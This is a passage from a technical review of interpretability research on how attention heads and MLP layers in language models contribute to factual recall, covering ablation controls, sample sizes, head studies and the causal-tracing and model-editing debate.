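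Matching by contribution is especially important if researchers also used contribution to choose the heads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested their method for this circularity. They were looking for heads that find an answer in a prompt of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, where one sentence let the model infer the answer but not copy it word for word. They scored every head by how much it raised the answer's logit when reading that sentence, minus its contribution when reading other text of the same length.

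In one experiment, each head was ablated by replacing its query vector with an average one. The head could then no longer direct its attention according to the content of the prompt, but it still passed on a mixture of information from the text. On 800 held-out prompts, ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the generated and correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000. When random heads were ablated instead, the overlap stayed between 0.358 and 0.402.

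Gema and colleagues tested whether the answer's logit falls simply because the removed heads were chosen for raising it. If so, removing heads that contribute just as much from other parts of the prompt should do similar damage. They ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and in all six models tested, the answers stayed about as good as with random heads removed.

This is good evidence that a head's contribution to the answer isn't enough to explain the collapse, but the two groups of heads may not be well matched. Gema and colleagues describe the groups' contributions as equally large, yet report that the distribution of scores has a long positive tail, so the most negative scores are probably smaller in magnitude. A head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the key sentence, and removing such a head should help the model. A stricter control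 would match the heads by their total contribution to the answer's logit.

A study of factual recall could compare two groups of heads that raise "Paris" relative to "Rome" by the same amount, one attending to "Eiffel Tower" and the other to other words. But the margin includes each head's direct contribution, so removing either group will lower it somewhat by arithmetic alone. Gema and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring the generated answers. Another solution is to choose heads without using the answer's logits, for example by their attention to the subject.

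### An unrelated task

A head that the model needs for everything could still do well in all these comparisons. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measured how important heads were for reproducing memorised text from several domains. Most of the important heads varied between domains, but in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, about 1.4% of all heads were important in every domain.

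Researchers can test for general damage by removing the same heads on an unrelated task. Huang subtracted the drop on arithmetic from the drop on copying:

| | Selected heads | Random heads, average | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 prompts per task | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 prompts per task | 0.056 | not given | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task | 0.492 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

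In the original GPT-2 experiment, the difference of 0.139 means that removing the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of the arithmetic answers by about 0.273. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets were at least as specific to copying as the selected heads. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger rerun, whatever the result, and it gave even weaker evidence of specificity. The selected heads clearly affect copying in GPT-2 small, but these results don't show that their effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads were clearly more specific than random ones.

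The three GPT-2 heads are all in layer 0, which is another reason for caution. The standard mechanism for copying repeated text needs two heads in successive layers, so these heads could at most perform its earlier step. Huang also used zero ablation, so some of the drop may come from losing the heads' constant output. For these reasons, Huang doesn't claim that the heads perform the copying.

Arithmetic was also a difficult control to interpret, because GPT-2 small can't do it. If p is the answer's probability, a small fall in the answer's logit lowers its log-probability by 1 − p times as much. On a copying prompt with the average log-probability of −0.83, p is about 44%, so a fall of 0.1 in the logit lowers the log-probability by only 0.056. On arithmetic, where p is close to zero, the same fall lowers it by nearly 0.1. The same general damage can therefore look almost twice as large on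 arithmetic as on copying, which may have hidden some real specificity.

For factual recall, a better control is another task the model can do, with its own right answer, rival answer and corrupted prompt. Copying a word from the prompt would work, as would choosing between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural noun. Researchers can then compare how far the margin drops on each task, in logits and as a percentage.

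Gema and colleagues ran the reverse comparison. They removed their heads for finding answers in the prompt, then tested recall from memory with questions about which country a city is in and 100 popular questions from the PopQA dataset. They also tested simple arithmetic. Average accuracy over the three tasks stayed near its baseline, while retrieval from the prompt collapsed. This supports the distinction between copying and recall, and shows that removing dozens of heads needn't cause general damage. However, the average could hide a loss on one task, and finding a sentence among thousands of tokens may be easier to disrupt than answering a short question. Finding other heads whose removal harms recall but spares retrieval would make the case much stronger.

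Kadir and Sonntag checked for general damage differently, by running the same test on sets that ought to cause it, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These sets scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the best selected set. This is some evidence that their score doesn't simply measure damage.

### Other phrasings of the same facts

A ranking of heads can stay almost the same on new examples and still depend on how the prompt is phrased. When Kadir and Sonntag selected heads on two random halves of their data, the two lists shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. When they changed the type of question, the lists typically shared only 55. A recall study should therefore test its heads on several phrasings of each held-out fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "You can find the Eiffel Tower in".

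The highest-ranked heads may be more likely than the rest to stay the same when a prompt is rephrased. Nguyen and colleagues compared three prompt formats for logical deduction, dividing the task into ten roles such as reading a fact or choosing a rule. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least three of the top five heads for every role were the same across formats. For most of the roles that involve reading information, the overlap fell to between 40% and 70% as the lists grew longer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that GPT-2 heads that promote a memorised answer over one in the prompt still did so when the opening phrase was reworded, but had less effect when the sentence structure changed.

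Averaging over phrasings can also hide separate mechanisms. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked separately at each of 1,000 prompts for the connections between components that matter when GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb. They found two groups of sentence templates, with substantial overlap in the important connections within each group and hardly any between the groups. A single ranking over all the prompts would mix the two. Breaking the drops down by phrasing, as well as by relation, would reveal such a split.

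### Stability under resampling

Most of the work on stability concerns circuits, which are sets of components or connections that together perform a task. A common measure of agreement between two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured it on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The paper used bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original sample, with repeats, until the new sample was the same size. Circuits from 100 such samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, compared with 0.799 for rephrased prompts.

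The higher figure for rephrasing doesn't mean that rephrasing matters less than resampling, because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which makes its circuit noisier. It also needn't contradict the nearly separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found, since they compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues first averaged over many prompts.

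Some of the instability comes from estimating effects with gradients, which a head study can avoid. Circuit methods often use these estimates because there are too many connections to test individually. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean when the effect was measured exactly, but often larger than the mean when it was estimated from gradients. Removing each head in turn gives its exact effect on each prompt, though this effect still varies from one fact to another. Wu and colleagues developed a more accurate gradient method that made circuits more stable under resampling but didn't remove the differences between templates.

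Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is a strict standard for short lists. Two top-ten lists that share nine heads score 9/11, or 0.82, while two top-five lists that share four score 4/6, or 0.67. The share of bootstrap samples in which each head makes the list is more informative than the average index. In one experiment in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), three runs with different random seeds selected between six and eight heads, with Jaccard indices from 0.56 to 0.86. The five heads that appeared in all three lists are the safest to name.

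Different lists of heads can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on all the frequency groups. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If several heads can do the same job, small changes in the data may determine which of them a method selects. An unstable list is a reason not to single out one head, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks a consistent way of recalling the fact.

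### Intervals, and how many facts and draws are enough

The bootstrap also gives a confidence interval for a drop. Researchers resample the held-out facts a few thousand times, recompute the average drop each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Huang used 2,000 resamples and got an interval of 0.353 to 0.474 around the drop of 0.412. If the facts come from a few relations, resampling whole relations is safer. A study with 500 facts from five relations has only five independent examples of how a head's effect varies between relations.

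This interval covers uncertainty from the choice of facts, but not from the choice of control heads. *Inherited Heads* (2026) points out that when a selected set is compared with a random one, resampling the test items measures the wrong variance, because a different random set could give a quite different result. The study therefore reports results for several random sets. Testing more facts won't remove the variation between sets, since much of it comes from real differences between heads.

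The number of facts depends on how much the drop varies. To estimate an average to within ±w with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / w)²

Huang's interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.31 between prompts, so 100 held-out prompts gave a precision of about ±0.06. Facts probably vary more than those prompts did. If their standard deviation is 1.5 logits, a precision of ±0.2 takes about 216 independent held-out facts, and ±0.1 takes about 864. The facts used to select the head are additional, and they also need to be numerous because a larger sample makes the selection more stable, as *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found for circuits in vision models.

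For one set of heads chosen in advance, 1,000 random sets are enough. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.007, compared with 0.022 from 100 draws. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are tested separately, the Holm correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, for the top head, which takes at least 2,879 draws. But there are only 143 other heads to compare it with, so a valid p-value can't be lower than 1/144. Comparison with other heads therefore can't establish a single head's effect at this threshold, so the evidence must come from the head's interval on held-out facts, corrected for the number of heads tested.

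## What head studies have found about factual recall

The best-known studies of heads in factual recall scored their experiments by probabilities, shares of answers, direct contributions to logits or changes in loss. None reported how much removing a single head lowers the margin between a clean and a corrupted prompt. To compare their numbers, we need to know what each study edited and how it scored the result.

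### Blocking attention to the subject

Most of this work starts from the three-stage account that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this account, early layers add information to the subject's vector, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention there extracts the matching attribute.

Part of the evidence for the last stage comes from an experiment in which Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. The right answer's probability fell by up to 60% of its original value, measured on the clean prompt alone. They blocked every head in several neighbouring layers at once, so the result shows roughly which layers need to move information from the subject to the last position, but not which heads move it. They also didn't compare the right answer with a rival, so the drop could include a loss of general information, such as that the answer is a city.

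### A memory head for capitals

Yu and colleagues looked for single heads that affect which capital a model gives when the one it remembers competes with a false one in the prompt. They took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b answered from memory and 100 on which it repeated the capital in the text. For each of the model's 384 heads, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. They then rescaled the most promising heads and kept the one whose rescaling changed the most answers, head 7 of layer 15.

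The intact model gave the remembered capital on 43% of all prompts and the city in the text on 26%. When Yu and colleagues reversed the memory head's output, these shares changed to 4% and 86% (88% in the abstract).

Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because MLP layers also store facts, so changing attention alone isn't enough.

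The head seems to specialise in geography. Yu and colleagues split the head's weight product W_O·W_V into its strongest directions and listed the words each one promotes, many of which were geographical. They then applied the same edit to CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact. The model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the text, and more answers that were neither. So the head matters for recalling capitals in this model, but the edit doesn't control memory in general.

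The size of the effect also depends on the countries in the sample. The intact model answered from memory more often for countries that appeared more often in its training data. The edit eliminated this pattern, so it must have removed more remembered answers for these countries than for those that appeared less often.

### Heads that suppress copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set up a similar contest with a wider range of facts. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer on 96% of its prompts.

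In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 (33%) and head 10 of layer 11 (37%) together supplied about 70% of all the direct contributions to logit(Google) − logit(Apple) that favoured the remembered answer, "Apple". The same heads perform copy suppression in the task with John and Mary. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit but do little to raise the logit of "Apple", so a head can help a remembered fact win without carrying any information about it.

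When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The absolute drop is only 3.5 percentage points, but the relative drop is 84%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, one of two reproductions from 2025, obtained almost exactly the same numbers by setting the two heads' attention to the false answer to zero. It also tried other wordings, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by". Each row of this table covers 10,000 prompts:

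| Sentence with the false answer | Sentence to complete | Remembered answers, intact | After the edit | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 65 | 347 | 84% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 2,186 | 506 | 1,680 | 77% |
| Plain | "Consider" | 603 | 87 | 516 | 86% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 45 | 6 | 39 | 87% |

The largest absolute drop is 43 times the smallest, but the relative drops are all similar. The prompt's wording strongly affects how often GPT-2 small answers from memory, but with every wording, most of those answers depend on the two heads' attention to the false answer.

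Ortu and colleagues also multiplied this attention by 5, which raised the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, the same edit to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

### What the reproductions confirmed

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) carried out the other reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but the team found that some did not. With the false statement removed, GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on 9,137. The main findings still held in both models after the team filtered the prompts again. Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the competition between the right and false answers, and a few heads that attend to the false answer had most of the influence.

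The reproductions give little support to the idea that these heads recall facts. The heads evidently suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false statements. In one experiment, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* replaced the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt already said that Apple developed the iPhone. Strengthening the heads' attention shouldn't have affected the answer if they suppressed only false statements, but GPT-2 small's share of right answers fell below 90% when the attention was multiplied by 5, and below 70% when it was multiplied by 10.

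Even when the copied answer is suppressed, the model may not recall the right one. In 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, the right answer is part of the subject's name. With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On 45% of those others, it gave neither of the two competing answers. Much of the rise to 50% in the original study therefore probably came from prompts where the model could copy the answer from the subject.

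Dotsinski and colleagues traced this problem to two subject areas, cars and computers, which make up over half of GPT-2 small's prompts. Most of these ask which company makes a product such as the "Honda Aviator". After the heads' attention was strengthened, remembered answers outnumbered copied ones only in these two areas and in internet and telecoms.

In Pythia-6.9B, the subject contains the answer on only 29% of the prompts. On the other prompts, strengthening the attention raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40%, so there is stronger evidence of real recall in this model.

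Changing the prompt can have as much effect as editing the heads. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the remembered answer on 49.8% of 4,329 prompts, compared with 5.0% in the original format. Strengthening the two heads' attention raised this share to 64%, or to 94% if we leave out the about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave neither answer.

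The head edits had much less effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head (layer 27, head 20) that strongly favoured the answer in the text. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer, raised the share of remembered answers from 15% to at most 22%. They suggest that either the mechanism is less concentrated in a few heads in this model, or direct contributions to the logits are a poor guide to which heads matter.

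Averaging over different kinds of facts can also hide important heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that head 5 of layer 24 in Pythia-6.9B contributed only 0.03 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. The head favoured the false answer in some answer categories and the remembered one in others.

### Subject, relation and mixed heads

In ordinary recall, the prompt doesn't contain a competing answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this case in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", that covered ten relations. They split each head's direct contribution to the right answer into the part it reads from the subject and the part it reads from the words of the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation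 part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and mixed otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt is about a different fact. For example, one raises "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This complicates the account of Geva and colleagues, in which attention extracts only the attribute that fits the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an understandable way, and all of them dealt with countries.

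Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and respond very little to the subject. Mixed heads respond to both the subject and the relation. On the Colosseum prompt, head 22 of layer 23 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.30 from the relation. The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads, raising the logits of many countries at once.

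The right answer can win because it gets support from both the subject and the relation, as in this invented example:

| Added to the logit of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If "Spain" is the rival answer, removing the subject heads lowers the logit difference by 2, while removing the relation heads has no effect. If "Rome" is the rival answer, the effects are reversed. Studies that only swap the subject therefore miss relation heads.

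Across Chughtai and colleagues' whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. The researchers measured this logit relative to the average over the vocabulary and left out several components that lower it. The percentages describe direct contributions to that logit in the intact model, not ablation drops or shares of a margin. If relation heads and MLP layers raise the logits of all countries about equally, their combined 54% would mostly cancel in the difference between "Italy" and "Spain".

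Chughtai and colleagues also ablated each group of components, cutting only its direct path to the logits because self-repair could otherwise hide the damage. They scored the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer. These are the results for four of the relations:

| Relation | Loss, intact | Increase without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
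|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Plays in the league called | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Which group of heads matters most depends on the relation. The percentages are hard to compare between rows because the starting losses differ. Cutting the subject heads raises the loss by 250% for countries and 170% for leagues, but the absolute rise is smaller for countries (1.3) than for leagues (2.7).

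The relation heads also show how much the choice of replacement matters. Cutting their direct path raised the loss on country prompts by 710%. But when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs for a different subject, the logit difference fell only slightly. This is because the heads matter a great deal for producing a country but have little effect on which country the model produces.

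This division was less clear in the larger Pythia-6.9B, where one relation head promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the words of the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. Earlier heads had apparently copied information about the athlete to the relation's positions. A head can therefore supply information about the athlete without attending to the athlete's name.

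### Why small contributions give small drops

If many heads add to the same answer, removing any one of them has little effect. Suppose that 20 heads each add 0.3 to logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), for a total of 6, and that nothing else changes when we remove some of them:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Relative drop | Odds of "Paris" against "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0% | 403 to 1 |
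| 1 | 5.7 | 5% | 299 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 50% | 20 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The model's ranking of "Paris" above "Rome" depends entirely on these heads, but each one has a relative drop of only 5%. The ranking doesn't change until all of them are ablated, so a score that only counts changed answers would show no effect from ablating any single head alone.

The real contributions may be about this small. On prompts about a landmark's country, four of the ten heads that contributed most in Pythia-2.8b were subject heads. If these four supplied the whole 18% equally, each would account for 4.5% of the right answer's logit.

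In a sweep over a large model, a real drop of 0.3 logits can be hard to distinguish from chance. Drops can also be this small because backup heads compensate for the removed head, so researchers need to remove heads together to tell redundant heads from additive ones.

### Models trained on false facts

Churina and colleagues studied what happens inside a model as it learns false answers. They further trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, varying how much of the text stated the false answer. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the text stated it, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more did.

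To find the heads involved, Churina and colleagues set one head's output to zero at the last position of the prompt and measured how the right answer's score changed relative to the false answer's. This is an absolute change on a single prompt, so it includes any constant boost the head gives one of the answers.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the late layers. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some were in much earlier layers, including layer 1. Only a few heads had large effects in either model.

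Churina and colleagues checked these results by replacing the whole vector at the last position with the corresponding vector from a model without the false training. This helped the right answer most in the late layers, by up to 4.3 on average in the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.0 in the smaller one. However, we would expect late replacements to work better anyway, because fewer altered layers remain to change the vector afterwards. After the final layer, the unembedding receives only the replacement vector.

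They also converted the vectors between layers into logits. For the question of which animal runs fastest, the 3-billion-parameter model's vectors gave "cheetah" a higher logit than the false answer, "tiger", until around layer 28 of 36, where the order reversed. On another question, it reversed as early as layer 9. If training on false answers often acts late in the network, some of the late heads may be where the false answer overrides the true one, and these needn't be the heads that supplied the true answer before the training.

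### Facts that change with time

Niwa and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled tests of heads in ordinary recall, using facts that change with time. They selected heads whose attention to the last subject token changed more when they replaced the relation, for example "played for" with "was attending", than when they replaced only the year. Then, in a single run, they removed what the top 10% of heads passed from that token to the last position. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of all heads would be about 100.

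On held-out facts, the right answer was no longer ranked first on 63% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, 52% in Ministral-8B and 67% in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing the same contribution from heads that responded more to the year changed only 2% to 5% of the answers.

Niwa and colleagues also drew 20 sets of matched control heads for each of their five data splits. They chose each control from the best-matching unselected heads in the same layer, with at most four candidates. Removing these controls changed 8% to 12% of the answers.

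The matching may be imperfect if the selected heads include the largest contributors in a layer, because every available substitute then contributes less. But this probably can't explain a gap of at least 40 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the selected heads matter as a group. It doesn't show how much any single head contributes or how many logits the group supplies.

Niwa and colleagues also showed that heads can deliver necessary information that isn't yet an answer. The last position attends directly to the year as well as to the subject. They ran the prompt with one year and added the difference between what attention delivered from that year and what it would have delivered from the other. This recovered roughly 37% to 49% of the difference in logits between the two prompts, but 1% or less when they held the MLP layers at the last position fixed.

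Attention brings the year to the last position, and MLP layers then use it to favour, for example, the team Ronaldo played for in that year. Attention to the year has a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect.

The year can also influence the answer through the subject, because the subject's tokens attend to it earlier in the network. To see how this route combines with the direct one, Niwa and colleagues let each model use either route alone or both together. In three of the four models, the separate gains in logit difference summed to within 5% of the joint gain. In the fourth, the sum was 7% lower than the joint gain. Weakening the subject route didn't strengthen the direct route, so there was no sign of self-repair between them. This fits the additivity seen in Pythia-2.8b, though the contributions here come from two routes instead of single heads.

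How much each route contributed depended on the relation. The route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the sum of the routes' separate gains for questions about the position someone held, but 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

### Comparing the studies

The main experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Block attention to the subject in several layers | Probability of the right answer falls by up to 60% |
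| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b | Reverse one head | Remembered answers fall from 43% to 4% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Ablate two heads | Remembered answers fall from 4.13% to 0.65% |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Cut the direct path of one type of head | Loss rises by 11% to 710% |
| Churina and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Zero one head at the last position | Largest changes in late layers of the 3-billion-parameter model |
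| Niwa and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Remove what the top 10% of heads pass on from the subject | Top answer changes on 52% to 67% of prompts |

The studies by Geva, Chughtai and Niwa and their colleagues still all support the idea that heads at the last position read information about the subject that earlier layers have already processed. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' swaps in GPT-2 small, where attention at layer 9 responded mainly to the subject.

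Several studies also found that the important heads vary with the kind of fact. The memory head for capitals didn't work on CounterFact, some heads in Pythia-6.9B switched roles between categories, and Chughtai and colleagues found different subject heads for sports and countries. The heads found for one relation are therefore a poor guide to factual recall in general.

The two studies that set a model's memory against its prompt found different kinds of head favouring memory. Yu and colleagues found a head that promotes geographical words, while Ortu and colleagues found heads that suppress copying. These findings need not conflict, since both kinds of head could easily exist in the same model. The studies also used different models and facts, and edited the heads differently. Yu and colleagues rescaled a head's whole output, whereas Ortu and colleagues strengthened only its attention to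 the false answer.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B also look contradictory at first. Dotsinski and colleagues changed few answers by editing one or two heads, while Niwa and colleagues changed 63% of answers by removing contributions from a tenth of the heads. The difference could come from the number of heads, since many small contributions add up, or from the tasks, since one set of prompts contained a false answer to copy and the other required ordinary recall. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to remove both small and large groups of heads on the same prompts.

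## From a drop to a claim about where a fact is stored

If ablating a head makes "Paris" lose its lead, the model was using that head, but the Eiffel Tower's location may still be stored in other weights. The best-known claim about where models store facts concerns MLP layers, and the debate over it is a good guide to how much evidence a similar claim about a head would need.

### Causal tracing and the storage hypothesis

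Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method they call causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
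3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The score is the probability that the clean vector brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

Like other restoring experiments, this one tests sufficiency.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

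Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP layers had to process the restored vector. They restored it as before but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values, which they call severing the MLPs. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers still worked. The effect of restoring it in the lowest layers therefore depended on the MLP layers in between. Severing attention made no comparable difference.

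From this they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector representing the subject and add its properties, which attention in higher layers copies to the last token. On this account, the MLP layers store the fact and the heads move it. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

The peak in the middle layers is much weaker when researchers swap the subject instead of adding noise, but the hypothesis also rested on editing. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix so that the old key produces it:

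W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector that makes W_new·k equal the new value, and C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text. The C⁻¹ term keeps the matrix's outputs for other keys as close as possible to what they were.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, editing made the new answer more probable than the true one on practically all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts.

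### Tracing is a poor guide to where edits work

An edit shows that a layer can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one. Meng and colleagues also found that the average tracing effect and the average edit success peaked in similar layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing effect and edit success agree for individual facts.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer and the success of a ROME edit at nine layers. Success meant the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, success should increase with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. A regression over all nine layers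 gave the same picture:

| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside those layers, but the edits still succeeded.

The regression probably makes the contrast look starker than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must lie between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for the tracing effect to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this one score, because Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with paraphrased prompts, GPT-2 XL, another dataset, and zeroing in place of causal tracing.

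"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested edits with other aims, because knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing or strengthening it than with overwriting it. Across these aims and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing results added at most 3.2 points. That largest gain came from edits that make the model give the right answer when the subject is noised, as it is in tracing.

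Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing shows where information is during a run, while editing shows where to intervene. Their result therefore removes most of the support that editing gave to the location Meng and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't refute that location. If the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact is right, a successful edit can't identify the layer that held the original.

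Later work mostly agrees. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up on more models that again found tracing to be a weak predictor, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced layer changed with the wording of the prompt. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are single examples, but if a fact were stored in one layer, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change the layer that tracing finds.

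Tracing is still in use. *Moir* (2026) relies on it to choose which layers to edit, even though the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Some evidence suggests that choosing layers this way helps. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to traced layers of Gemma 3 scored 95.2 for reliability, against 94.8 for edits to the last three layers. The gap was wider on a finer-grained test of generalisation, at 75.0 against 70.9.

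### What a successful edit can hide

Editing is no better as a test of attention heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined heads that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. Steering the model at those heads with the original method worked much better than steering it at random ones. The paper then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edits at the selected heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. The best edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, so this success isn't strong evidence that the selected heads matter. The task wasn't factual recall, but an optimised vector added at any of many places in a network could probably make it answer "Rome" too.

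Edits can also change more than the fact they target. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, points out that after the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model mentions Rome more readily than it mentioned Paris before. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that when ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gives British answers about his wife and other parts of his life.

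According to Liu and colleagues, editing one fact can change the subject's other facts because the edit is made at the last subject token, where the model hasn't yet processed the relation. When they added noise to the words of the relation instead of the subject, the most important site moved to the last token of the relation, with MLP layers active from the early layers to the middle-late ones. Editing there, with an extra constraint to protect other subjects, outperformed earlier methods by over 30% at preserving the subject's other facts. Restoring clean outputs can only find places that carry the information that the noise destroyed, so tracing with a noised subject was likely to point to the subject's tokens.

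### Restoring, severing and zeroing in 17 models

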